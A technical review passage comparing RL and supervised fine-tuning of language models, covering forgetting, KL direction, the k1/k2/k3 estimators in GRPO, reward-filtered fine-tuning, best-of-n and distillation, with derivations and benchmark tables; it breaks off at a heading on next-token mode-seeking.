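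Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that the evidence that RL resists forgetting comes mostly from outdated or homogeneous benchmarks. On a new and more varied set of multimodal reasoning tasks, they found that standard RL still causes serious forgetting. RL may keep its advantage over supervised fine-tuning on such tasks, but on-policy sampling alone does not guarantee low forgetting.

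### "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes"

A dispute related to forgetting is whether what a model learns in fine-tuning carries over to new problems. The dispute's slogan is the title of a 2025 paper by Chu and colleagues, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. According to *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), they and others found that supervised models memorised training prompts and did worse outside the training distribution, in text and vision, while RL models improved both inside and outside it. Chu and colleagues also found that RL needed supervised fine-tuning first, to stabilise the format of the model's answers.

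Later work disputes how general the finding is. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that Chu and colleagues used synthetic tasks and trained without long written-out reasoning. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* reports that, with appropriate data, ordinary supervised fine-tuning can generalise as well as RL or better.

*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers the most informative rebuttal. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning. RL raised the average score on these from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised fine-tuning on one correct solution per problem did worse than RL, but RL had used eight samples per problem, so they then matched the number of samples. With as many correct solutions as RL had seen, about 39,000, supervised fine-tuning came close to RL. When they added about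 98,000 solutions with wrong final answers to match RL's total, it matched or slightly outperformed RL.

With one solution per problem, training on solutions from the RL-trained model generalised better than training on solutions from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, and a 70:30 mixture of the two was better still. With the full amount of data, the best mixture was 90:10, and it beat RL.

This is strong evidence that the supervised loss, and therefore forward KL, does not prevent generalisation. It is weaker evidence that supervised fine-tuning can replace RL, since 90% of the best dataset came from a model that RL had already trained. Format may explain part of the differences here too. The model trained on Qwen3-14B's solutions scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, where guessing would score about 10%.

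### Whether "mode-seeking" adds anything

Chen and colleagues say RL is mode-seeking because its samples are on-policy. They illustrate this with simulated bell curves, an "old" one for prior knowledge and a "new" one for the task to learn, and measure forgetting as lost overlap with the old curve. When the model was a single bell curve, forward KL forgot less. At a gain of 0.9 on the new curve, overlap with the old one had fallen by 0.64 under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. When the model was a mixture of two curves, forward KL lost 0.12 and reverse KL almost nothing. Chen and colleagues think real language models resemble the mixture.

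The mixture result depends on the settings. The forward-KL run that forgot had a learning rate of 0.15, fifteen times that of the reverse-KL run. At the reverse-KL run's learning rate, forward KL failed to learn the new curve. Reverse KL also began to forget when the new curve lay further from where the model started.

The two runs may also have had different targets. The forward-KL samples came only from the new curve, so that run's optimum does not include the old one. The main text describes both objectives as fits to the new curve, but the appendix gives the target as a mixture of old and new. If the reverse-KL run used the mixture, only its target included the old curve.

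A lemma in *RL's Razor* raises a more basic problem for the label. With a non-negative reward R, policy gradient follows

Σ π(y) R(y) ∇log π(y).

Let q(y) = π(y) R(y)/Z be the current policy reweighted by reward, where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. If q stays fixed during the step, the gradient of KL(q ‖ π) is −Σ q(y) ∇log π(y), which is the policy gradient divided by −Z. Each RL step is therefore also a forward-KL step towards the model's own output distribution, reweighted by reward. With a KL penalty, the objective of the whole run is still a reverse KL to the reward-tilted policy. The same run could be called mode-covering based on a single step or mode-seeking based on the final optimum.

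Shenfeld's RL without a KL penalty and Iterative-SFT also produced little forgetting, though neither minimises reverse KL to a fixed target. Iterative-SFT minimises an ordinary supervised loss for a whole epoch at a time. Also, mode-seeking predicts low forgetting only if old and new abilities occupy separate modes, as Chen and colleagues assume.

The simpler description, that the model learns from its own samples, needs no such assumption. It also explains why RL should be slow to teach unfamiliar tasks, since a model rarely samples responses far from what it already does. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* reports this for vision-language models learning jigsaw puzzles, which were new to them. The models learned quickly with supervised fine-tuning but forgot prior knowledge, while with RL they learned more slowly and kept it.

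The direction of the KL divergence may still have some effect on forgetting. Neither Shenfeld's group nor Chen's used on-policy samples to train language models towards one fixed target with both forward and reverse KL, which f-DPG allows, and then tested the models' earlier abilities.

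## Whether training code follows the direction its formula names

RL papers usually write the penalty as KL(π ‖ π₀), a reverse KL, but the training code may compute the gradient of something else. Summing over every possible response is infeasible, so the code estimates the divergence from responses the model has just sampled. What the penalty minimises depends on which estimate the code uses and where it inserts it, and with one popular choice, a run labelled "reverse KL" follows a forward-KL gradient.

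### Three estimates of one number

Practitioners use three estimators, k1, k2 and k3, which they trace to a blog post by Schulman (2020), *Approximating KL Divergence*. For a response y sampled from the model, let u = π₀(y)/π(y). Then

k1 = −log u

k2 = ½ (log u)²

k3 = u − 1 − log u.

The first, k1, is the log ratio from the definition of KL(π ‖ π₀), so its expected value over the model's samples equals the KL divergence. But it is noisy, and it can be negative even though KL divergence never is (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025, *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models*). k3 adds u − 1 to k1. This term averages to zero over the model's samples, so k3 is also right on average, and it is never negative. Schulman describes k2 as a good but biased estimator.

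If the reference policy gives responses A and B probability 0.5 each, and the model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the true reverse KL is 0.368.

| Estimator | Value if the sample is A | Value if the sample is B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.368 |
| k2 | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.285 |
| k3 | 0.143 | 2.391 | 0.368 |

k3 owes its reputation for low noise to models that are still close to the reference. If the model gave A and B 0.6 and 0.4, k1 would be 0.182 or −0.223, while k3 would be 0.016 or 0.027, and the true value is 0.020. In the table, k3 varies slightly more than k1 does. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, warn that its variance can even be infinite when the two distributions differ greatly in their tails.

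### From a value to a gradient

Training uses the gradient of the penalty, and a good estimate of the value need not have a good gradient. If k is right on average, the reverse KL is Σ π(y) k(y). The model's probabilities appear both in π(y) and inside k(y), so the gradient has two parts:

∇KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) ∇k(y) + Σ π(y) k(y) ∇log π(y).

The first sum comes from the change in the estimate on each sample, and the second from the change in how often the model produces that sample. Adding k to the loss gives only the first sum, because the software differentiates the loss with the samples held fixed, while subtracting k from the reward gives only the second through the policy gradient. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this problem because its samples come from a dataset that does not depend on the model, so differentiating the loss gives the whole forward-KL gradient.

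Differentiating each estimator as a loss term gives:

- For k1, ∇k1 = ∇log π(y), which averages to zero. The penalty adds noise and no restraint.
- For k2, ∇k2 = log[π(y)/π₀(y)] ∇log π(y), whose average is the reverse-KL gradient.
- For k3, ∇k3 = (1 − u) ∇log π(y). The 1 averages to zero, and since π(y)u = π₀(y), the rest averages to −Σ π₀(y) ∇log π(y). That is the gradient of KL(π₀ ‖ π), the forward KL from the reference.

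The biased estimator is therefore the only one of the three with the correct gradient. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that the restraint from k3 is entirely a side effect of its extra term, u − 1, which was added only to reduce noise. Multiplying that term by any number λ leaves the estimator's average value unchanged but multiplies the gradient by λ.

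Putting k1 in the reward gives the reverse-KL gradient. The first sum is zero for k1, so the second sum, which the policy gradient computes, is the entire gradient. For k3, the first sum is the forward-KL gradient, so the second is the reverse-KL gradient minus the forward-KL gradient. The next table gives the expected gradients with respect to the log-odds of A in the A and B example. A positive number means the penalty pulls the model back towards the reference.

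| Penalty | Expected gradient | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the loss | Zero | 0 |
| k2 in the loss | Reverse KL | 0.198 |
| k3 in the loss | Forward KL | 0.400 |
| k1 in the reward | Reverse KL | 0.198 |
| k3 in the reward | Reverse KL minus forward KL | −0.202 |

With k3 in the reward, the penalty here pushes the model away from the reference. k3 is large for B because the model has made B rare, so the penalty lowers B's reward and makes B rarer still.

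### The penalty in GRPO

PPO for RLHF normally puts k1 in the reward. GRPO, introduced in the DeepSeekMath paper, instead subtracts β times k3 at every token as a separate term in the loss. The penalty is written as KL(π ‖ π₀), but its gradient at each token is that of a forward KL. Tang and Munos simulated the effect of this with 100 possible responses and an ordinary policy gradient. With k3 in the loss, training approached the optimum of a forward-KL penalty, described in the discussion of targets, rather than the reward-tilted policy.

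Liu and colleagues describe k3 in the loss as a first-order approximation to the reverse-KL gradient. This is consistent with k3 giving the exact forward-KL gradient, because the two gradients agree near the reference. They differ for responses whose probability has changed a lot. Under the f-DPG pseudo-rewards, forward KL gives only a slight penalty to a response the model produces far too often, but a large reward to one it produces far too rarely.

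That large reward should protect responses the model is about to drop, but only if the model samples them. Suppose the model in the example gives A and B probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. The expected pull is then 0.49, and about 99% of it comes from samples of B. About 95% of five-response batches contain no B, and the pull in those batches averages only about 0.005. A forward-KL penalty estimated this way is therefore least reliable when the model has almost stopped producing a response.

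GRPO also departs from the penalised objective by dividing each response's advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that with rewards of 0 and 1 and large groups, this amounts to maximising 2 arcsin √p, where p is the probability of a correct answer. The division multiplies the reward gradient by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 10 at p = 0.99, but leaves the penalty gradient unchanged. The same β therefore restrains the model less on prompts that it nearly always solves. Even with a corrected estimator, GRPO's target would not be the reward-tilted policy for that β.

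Moving k1 into the reward can make matters worse in GRPO. If every response in a group is correct, their penalised rewards differ only in the penalty, and GRPO cancels β when it divides by the standard deviation of those rewards. The penalty then has as much influence as a reward normally would, however small β is. This may partly explain why GRPO with the penalty in the reward collapsed on all three models Yao and colleagues tried.

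### Tokens and whole responses

The reverse KL between two models' whole responses is the expected sum of their token-level KLs over prefixes sampled from the model being trained. Code can therefore estimate it one token at a time. The gradient does not separate in the same way, because an early token also affects which prefixes come later.

Suppose the model and the reference both choose 0 or 1 as the first token with equal probability. After a 0, the model's second-token distribution matches the reference's, and after a 1, the KL between the two distributions is 2. The KL between whole responses is 1, and the model could reduce it by starting with 1 less often. A loss that sums token-level KLs has no gradient toward that change, because the first token's log ratio is zero.

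In the full gradient, the weight on each token is the sum of the log ratios from that token to the end of the response. Using k1 in the reward includes the later log ratios if the code credits each token with the penalties that follow it, but a token-level k2 loss omits them. Liu and colleagues prove that k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss have the same gradient, but they treat the whole response as one action. Their result therefore applies to a loss that squares the log ratio of the whole response, not to one that sums the squared log ratios of individual tokens.

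Omitting the later terms changes where training ends up. At the reward-tilted policy, r(y) − β log[π(y)/π₀(y)] is the same for every response, so the full gradient is zero. Without those terms, the gradient at this policy is generally nonzero, and training pushes the model towards tokens after which it departs further from the reference.

When k3 is used in the loss, "forward KL" describes only the comparison at each token. The model still generates the prefixes, whereas a forward KL between whole responses would average over prefixes from the reference. Tang and Munos point out that the resulting gradient is not even a partial gradient of either sequence-level KL.

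### Measured effects

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with four forms of the penalty. They used RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other responses to the prompt but does not divide by a standard deviation. With k1 in the loss, training became unstable at several values of β. With k3 in the reward, training partly or completely collapsed at every value, as might be expected from a penalty that pushes the model away from the reference. Training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss.

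At β = 0.05, putting k1 in the reward produced more accurate models than putting k3 in the loss. The average relative improvement for Qwen was 6.2% on mathematics and 19.1% on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, it was 15.9% and 3.7%. Shah and colleagues also trained Qwen with k3 in both the reward and the loss, which restores the full reverse-KL gradient. This also did better than k3 in the loss alone. The gradient therefore matters more here than the choice of estimator.

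But the strength of the penalty can differ at the same β. In the A and B example, k3 in the loss pulls the model toward the reference twice as hard as k1 in the reward. A larger β lowered accuracy with both in these experiments, so some of k1's advantage may come from a weaker penalty. Tang and Munos avoided this problem by plotting reward against the KL from the reference. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model training on mathematics, k3 in the loss and the correct token-level gradient gave similar curves. They attribute this to the model staying close to the reference, where the two directions nearly agree. They measured reward on the training task, so the two methods could still differ on other subjects.

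The gap was large when the model started far from its target. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model on its own samples to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model. The correct token-level gradient steadily reduced the reverse KL between the two models, and the full gradient for whole responses reduced it faster. Training with k3 in the loss made little progress. Because they measured success by reverse KL, this shows that k3 in the loss minimises reverse KL poorly. It does not show that forward KL is a worse objective.

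Yao and colleagues restored the later-token terms in GRPO by adding them after normalising the rewards. They measured how often at least one of 16 attempts at a problem succeeded. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 45.2% with this correction, 22.0% with a conventional penalty in the loss and 27.5% with no penalty. The 4-billion-parameter model scored lower with the correction (42.2%) than with the conventional penalty (50.9%). The corrected method uses k1, so a comparison with GRPO's usual k3 loss reflects both the change in the penalty's direction and the added terms.

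All these derivations assume that the samples come from the current model. Large training systems often use samples from slightly older copies, and none of the four forms gives the exact gradient for those samples without further weighting. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies which weights each variant needs. The average of k3 over such samples estimates neither the forward nor the reverse KL, according to PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* page. An inexact penalty can still be useful. In runs by Shah and colleagues with old samples, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss both stabilised training that was unstable without a penalty.

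### Reading comparisons of "forward" and "reverse" runs

A paper's formula does not establish which direction a run followed. Lambert describes the penalty as a reverse KL estimated on the policy's own samples, and notes that the open-instruct library applies it directly in the loss with β = 0.05. For a single token, this penalty is a reverse KL if the estimator is k2, a forward KL if it is k3, and no penalty at all if it is k1. The names also vary between papers. Tang and Munos, for example, call KL(π₀ ‖ π) the reverse KL.

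Swapping the two distributions inside k3 does not produce a clean comparison either. The swapped estimator, u log u − u + 1, averages to the forward KL over the model's samples. But differentiating it as a loss gives the gradient of ½(log u)² averaged over samples from the reference. In the A and B example, that gradient is 0.754, while the gradient of the forward KL is 0.400. An experiment that used the two versions of k3 as losses would therefore compare a forward KL labelled "reverse" with a squared log ratio labelled "forward".

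The f-DPG experiments of Go and colleagues do not have this problem, because their pseudo-rewards come from the full gradient for whole responses. Ablations that remove GRPO's penalty are harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues, for example, found that setting β to zero usually made little difference to forgetting. If their code used the published form of GRPO, they removed a token-level forward-KL penalty, so the result is weak evidence of how a reverse-KL penalty would have affected forgetting.

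## Supervised fine-tuning on reward-filtered samples

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning differs from RL in both its target and the direction of its KL. Developers can remove the difference in target by sampling training responses from the reference policy and weighting or filtering them by reward. The loss is still maximum likelihood on a fixed dataset, so training still follows a forward-KL gradient.

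### From weighting to filtering

As with demonstrations, the forward KL from the reward-tilted policy to the model equals −Σ πᵦ(y) log π(y) plus a constant. Writing out πᵦ turns this expression into

−(1/Z) Σ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) log π(y).

This is the supervised loss on samples from the reference policy, with each sample weighted by exp(r(y)/β)/Z, as in the loss Mu and colleagues derived. Minimising it fits the model to the same target as penalised RL, but with forward KL.

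If correct responses earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, a wrong response gets exp(−1/β) times the weight of a correct one. This factor is 0.135 at β = 0.5 and 0.000045 at β = 0.1. As β approaches zero, so does the weight on wrong responses, and the target becomes the filtered policy, which gives A, B and C probabilities of 2/3, 1/3 and 0 in the running example.

How close the tilted policy is to this limit depends on the prompt. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, prove that the total variation between the two targets is

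e^(−1/β)(1 − s)/[s + e^(−1/β)(1 − s)],

where s is the reference policy's probability of answering correctly. This is also the tilted policy's probability of a wrong answer. At β = 0.5 it is 0.015 in the running example, but 0.93 on a hard prompt where s is 0.01. At β = 0.1 it is below 0.005 even on the hard prompt.

The two directions of KL behave very differently in the limit. Let a be the model's probability of a correct answer, p the filtered target, and π_c the model's distribution among its correct answers. The forward KL is

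KL(p ‖ π) = −log a + KL(p ‖ π_c),

so it is finite for a model that makes mistakes. The untouched reference policy is wrong 10% of the time and has a forward KL of only 0.105. A policy that is never wrong but gives A 0.9 and B 0.1 has a forward KL of 0.201. The reverse KL to the filtered target is infinite for any model that is ever wrong. If it is multiplied by β before taking the limit, as in the penalised objective, it tends to 1 − a, the error rate, and the proportions among correct answers drop out.

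### The methods that use it

Reward-weighted regression, an RL method that predates language models, multiplies each sample's log-probability by the reward itself instead of its exponential. For the case where negative rewards get no weight, *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes the resulting target as the sampling distribution reweighted by reward. With rewards of 1 and 0, this is the same as filtering. With graded rewards, adding a constant to every reward changes the target. For example, rewards of 1.0 and 0.5 give weights in the ratio 2 to 1, but adding 1 to both changes the ratio to 4 to 3. Exponential weights avoid this problem because the constant cancels.

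RAFT, or reward-ranked fine-tuning, repeats the filtering in rounds. In each round, the developer samples several responses to each prompt, usually from the current model, keeps those with the highest reward, and fine-tunes the current model on them. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) contrasts RAFT with STaR, an earlier method for teaching models to reason. STaR restarts from the original model in every round and trains on one response per problem, generated greedily, by always choosing the most probable next token. For difficult problems, the prompt includes the answer and the model only has to supply the reasoning. The greedy responses and the reasoning written with the answer in view are not samples from the reference policy, so STaR's target is not exactly the filtered distribution.

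A related method, ReST-EM, is named after expectation-maximisation, a procedure for fitting models with hidden variables. *BRiTE* (2025) interprets filtering methods in general this way. The observed event is a correct answer, and the hidden variable is the response that led to it. The expectation step finds the distribution of responses given that they are correct, which is the current policy with its wrong responses filtered out. Sampling responses and discarding the wrong ones approximates this distribution. The maximisation step fits the model to the remaining samples. If both steps are exact, the probability of a correct answer never falls from one round to the next, but this guarantee does not extend to the variety of responses.

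The first round trains on samples from the filtered reference policy, but each later round filters the model from the previous round. If every fit is exact and rewards are 0 or 1, the later rounds change nothing. With exponential weights, k rounds multiply the reference probabilities by exp(k r(y)/β), which is equivalent to dividing β by k. *Agent Q* (2024) notes that these methods penalise divergence only implicitly, by limiting the number of rounds. With exponential weights, running fewer rounds has the same effect as using a larger β, and so a stronger penalty.

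### Best-of-n

A developer can also sample n responses from the reference policy and keep the one with the highest reward. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the distribution of the winner when no two responses have the same reward:

πₙ(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ.

F(y) is the probability that a reference sample has a reward no higher than y's, and F⁻(y) is the probability that its reward is strictly lower. Suppose A earns a reward of 0.9, B earns 1.0 and C earns 0. With n = 4, best-of-n selects A, B and C with probabilities 0.24, 0.76 and 0.0001. These probabilities would be the same if A earned 0.999, because best-of-n uses only the ranking of the rewards.

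If every response has a small probability, πₙ(y) is approximately n π₀(y) F(y)ⁿ⁻¹. Best-of-n is therefore close to a reward-tilted policy with reward log F(y) and β = 1/(n − 1).

Beirami and colleagues prove that log n − (n − 1)/n is an upper bound on the KL from the reference policy, although many papers give it as the exact value. If no response has a probability above δ, the bound exceeds the true KL by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, so it is accurate when n²δ is much less than 1. Except at n = 1, it becomes exact only in the limit where individual responses have negligible probability. For two equally likely responses with rewards of 0 and 1, the true KL never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula gives 3.17 at n = 64.

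Verifiable rewards violate the assumption of unique rewards, even when every response is improbable, because different responses can receive the same reward. If the developer picks at random among tied winners, best-of-n keeps correct answers in the same proportions as the reference model and returns a wrong answer only when all n samples are wrong. Its KL divergence from the reference model is then at most −log s for any n, where s is the reference model's probability of answering correctly.

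Fine-tuning on the highest-reward sample from each set of n minimises the forward KL to the best-of-n distribution. *BOND* (2024) mixes this loss with the reverse KL to the same distribution, which it minimises as penalised RL. With n = 8, an equal mixture reduced both divergences and raised the reward ranking of the outputs significantly more than forward KL alone. However, the forward term uses samples from the reference policy and the reverse term uses samples from the model being trained, so the mixture changes both the source of the samples and the direction of the KL.

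### How finite samples lose rare answers

Exact filtering multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 1/s, where s is the reference policy's success rate on the prompt, but a dataset contains only some of those answers. A response with probability 0.01 is absent from 64 samples with probability 0.99⁶⁴, or about 53%, and the forward KL from the dataset to the model then does not penalize the model for dropping it. Likewise, if the reference policy solves a problem 1% of the time, 64 attempts produce no correct response about 53% of the time, so filtering also shifts the training set towards easier problems.

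Repeated rounds compound the loss. Suppose every response to a prompt is correct, so filtering removes nothing, and each round fits the model exactly to 64 samples from the previous round's model. The rare answer's expected share stays at 0.01, but the answer cannot return once it is missing from a round's samples. It has about a 66% chance of having disappeared after two rounds and 74% after three. On average, the probability that two of the model's responses differ falls by 1/64 of its current value in each round, or by a quarter with only four samples per prompt. Population geneticists call this process genetic drift.

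Drift is slower in real training, because a model that takes a few small steps does not fit its samples exactly and may learn an answer's style from other prompts. But drift can still reduce variety under forward KL, even when the model is not misspecified and the target is not narrow. A lack of variety after several rounds of filtering is therefore only weak evidence of misspecification or a narrow target.

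### What filtering has in common with policy gradient

The lemma in *RL's Razor* implies that filtered supervised training and unpenalised policy gradient begin with the same expected gradient, up to scale, because the model is initially the reference policy. The gradients start to differ as training moves the model away from that policy.

Suppose the model in the running example now gives the three responses probabilities of 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01, with an adjustable score for each response as before. Training on the filtered samples lowers A's score and raises B's, because the target ratio of A to B is still 2 to 1. Policy gradient raises both scores, A's about four times as fast as B's.

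Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, express the relationship as a lower bound. For any positive u, u ≥ 1 + log u, with equality only at u = 1. Setting u = π(y)/π₀(y) and multiplying by a non-negative reward gives

Σ π(y) r(y) ≥ Σ π₀(y) r(y) [1 + log(π(y)/π₀(y))].

The left side is the expected reward. The right side, apart from a constant, is the reward-weighted log-likelihood, so supervised training on filtered data raises a lower bound on the RL objective. The bound is loose when the model is far from the policy that generated the data.

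| Policy (A, B, C) | Expected reward | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Reference: 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Filtered: 0.667, 0.333, 0 | 1.000 | 0.995 |
| Mostly A: 0.90, 0.10, 0 | 1.000 | 0.814 |
| A only: 1, 0, 0 | 1.000 | −∞ |

Qin and Springenberg treat the looseness as a defect and tighten the bound by multiplying each sample's weight by the ratio of its probability under a second distribution to its probability under the reference. If the second distribution is the current model, the gradient becomes the policy gradient on stored samples. But the table shows that the looseness also protects B. The three policies without errors have the same expected reward, and only the bound distinguishes between them, so tightening it weakens forward KL's preference for coverage.

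A model trained with the new weights scored 66.7% on the 2024 AIME and did better than one trained on the same data without them. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and Xiong and colleagues left it out of their own tests because its results were too noisy. In an independent comparison on rejection-sampled data, *On the Generalization of SFT* found a smaller gain, from 30.28 to 31.86 on average across five mathematics benchmarks. That paper proposes a competing method, dynamic fine-tuning, which weights each token's loss by the model's own probability for that token.

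A derivation in *GFT* (2026) helps explain what these weights do. Supervised training on a single demonstration has the same expected gradient as policy gradient with a reward of 1 for reproducing it exactly and an importance weight of 1/π(y). This weight makes an improbable demonstration count as much as a probable one. Dynamic fine-tuning cancels the weight token by token, so the model learns least from the tokens to which it assigns the lowest probability. In *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2026) analyse dynamic fine-tuning as reward-weighted regression and report that it helps in some reasoning domains but is unstable on other tasks. Average accuracy doesn't measure whether any of these weightings preserved rare correct answers.

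### RAFT against RL

*Agent Q* reported in 2024 that filtered fine-tuning tended to do worse than RL, particularly in reasoning. Xiong and colleagues found a smaller gap when they tuned every method's settings. They trained two models on mathematics problems, with four responses per prompt, and averaged accuracy over three benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
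| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ corrects for small changes in the model between sampling and training. It weights each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and limits how much that ratio can affect an update. Adding the weighting without the limit made RAFT perform worse.

These results provide little evidence about KL direction, because RAFT++ is close to a policy gradient with rewards of 1 and 0. REINFORCE in this study used rewards of 1 and −1, which are the same rewards doubled, minus 1. On fresh samples from the current model, subtracting a constant from every reward does not change the expected gradient, so the only effect is to double it. The differences in the table must come mainly from noise in small samples, reused samples and the details of each update. In a separate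 ablation, most of GRPO's advantage over REINFORCE came from ignoring prompts on which every response was wrong.

RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but its entropy also fell much faster. Its progress slowed after about 100 iterations, and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues conclude that negative examples maintain exploration. Drift is a more specific explanation for part of the difference in entropy. When all four responses to a prompt are correct, RAFT++ still makes them more probable, whereas GRPO makes no update. A looser upper limit on the probability ratio stabilised the entropy of RAFT++ and improved its later results, even though it still trained only on correct responses.

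### Changing the divergence while keeping the filtered target

Kruszewski and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of KL direction. They take the filtered reference policy as a fixed target, draw all samples from the model being trained, and vary only the divergence, using Go's f-DPG with α-divergences. The divergence is forward KL at α = 0 and approaches reverse KL as α approaches 1. They also show that the forward-KL version reduces to ordinary filtered fine-tuning if the samples come from a fixed pool generated by the reference policy, though their experiments do not include ordinary filtered fine-tuning.

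The task was to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. The starting model was a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek prover, which was trained on about 10,000 problems and tested on 200 others. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and pass@256 is the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts. The last column measures the variety of the lemmas and earlier theorems used in the proofs.

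| Run | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Entropy of premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.3% | 86.5% | 4.14 |
| α = 0 (forward KL) | 61.8% | 88.0% | 3.90 |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% | 3.87 |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 3.47 |
| α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 2.54 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% | 2.60 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% | 3.94 |

Raising α from 0.25 to 0.999 increased single-attempt accuracy by almost 10 points but reduced the number of problems solved within 256 attempts by 14. Both GRPO without a penalty and the α = 0.999 run made many problems easy that the original model had solved only some of the time, but made others unsolvable within 256 attempts. At α = 0.25, only three problems became unsolvable. With the target and sample source held fixed, the choice of divergence affected the trained model as the direction account predicts.

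The α = 0.999 run is an unusual representative of reverse KL, however. Exact reverse KL is infinite here, and for α between 0 and 1 Kruszewski and colleagues prove that

D_α(π ‖ p) = (1 − aᵅ)/[α(1 − α)] + aᵅ D_α(π_c ‖ p),

where a and π_c are again the model's accuracy and its distribution among correct answers. The first term penalises wrong answers and the second penalises distorted proportions among correct ones. At α = 0.999 and an accuracy of 72%, the first term is about 280. Dropping half of the target's correct probability adds about 0.5 to the second term, which a gain of 0.05 percentage points in accuracy would offset. Training at this setting is therefore nearly the same as maximising accuracy with no penalty, which explains why its results resemble those of unpenalised GRPO.

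GRPO with β = 0.1 is a better test of the penalised objective. At that β the tilted policy is almost identical to the filtered one, even on hard prompts, and Kruszewski and colleagues had turned off division by the standard deviation, which would have changed β's effect. GRPO's results were close to those of forward KL on all three measures. The direction of the KL therefore made little difference if GRPO's penalty followed a reverse-KL gradient. But if the code used GRPO's usual k3 loss, the penalty followed a forward-KL gradient at each token, and the comparison doesn't show whether direction matters.

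None of the runs came near the target, which would be correct on every attempt. Training lasted only about three passes through the problems, and the α-divergence runs also capped the pseudo-reward at 10 because training with small α was unstable without a cap. Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the divergence used within a restricted family of models, but acknowledge that the divergence could also affect diversity by changing the path of training. They suggest starting with a low α and raising it gradually. The path would matter if the final model kept more variety than one trained at a high α throughout. Otherwise, the difference would more likely lie in the optimum.

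## Distillation, where the target is known

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model, which is usually larger. A developer who runs the teacher can read the probability it assigns to every possible next token, and can therefore compute forward and reverse KL against the same target on the same text. This lets the developer vary the direction of the divergence separately from the source of the samples.

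### Two separate choices

After a context c, which is the prompt plus the response so far, the teacher gives next-token probabilities p(· | c) and the student gives π(· | c). The loss adds up a divergence D between them over the positions t of a response:

L = average over responses of Σₜ D(p(· | cₜ), π(· | cₜ)).

The responses may come from the teacher, the student or a fixed dataset, and the divergence at each token may be forward or reverse KL. Forward KL on the student's own text needs no importance weights, because the divergence at each token can be summed over the whole vocabulary. As with other token-level losses, training usually ignores how a token affects later contexts.

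Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, explain why the direction of the KL and the source of the training text are often chosen together. When the KL is defined over whole responses, its direction determines whether it averages over the teacher's responses or the student's, so a method derived from that formula has both choices fixed.

The generalised Jensen–Shannon divergence lies between the two directions. In the form that Kim and Baek (2026), in *Explain in Your Own Words*, give, it compares both models with a mixture m = w p + (1 − w) π:

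JS = w KL(p ‖ m) + (1 − w) KL(π ‖ m).

At w = ½, this is the ordinary Jensen–Shannon divergence. It approaches forward KL as w goes to 0 if divided by w, and reverse KL as w goes to 1 if divided by 1 − w.

Early distillation used forward KL, often on responses that the teacher had written. *MiniLLM* (2023) switched to a reverse KL between whole responses, on the grounds that forward KL makes a student put probability on text the teacher would never write. This also meant training the student on its own text. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) then introduced generalised knowledge distillation (GKD), which allows different choices of both the divergence and the source of the text. In one of its tests, on school mathematics problems, the teacher and student had the same architecture, and the teacher's accuracy was 20.5% against the student's 14.4%. Students trained on their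 own text did better than those trained on fixed text. A student with the teacher's architecture can represent the teacher exactly, so the benefit of on-policy samples does not depend on misspecification.

On-policy distillation now usually means training the student on text it generates, using reverse KL to the teacher as the loss. This is a case of KL-penalised RL. If the reward is log[p(y)/π₀(y)], where p is the teacher and π₀ is the reference policy, and the penalty coefficient β is 1, then the reward-tilted policy is the teacher.

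### Does mode-seeking apply to next-token distributions?

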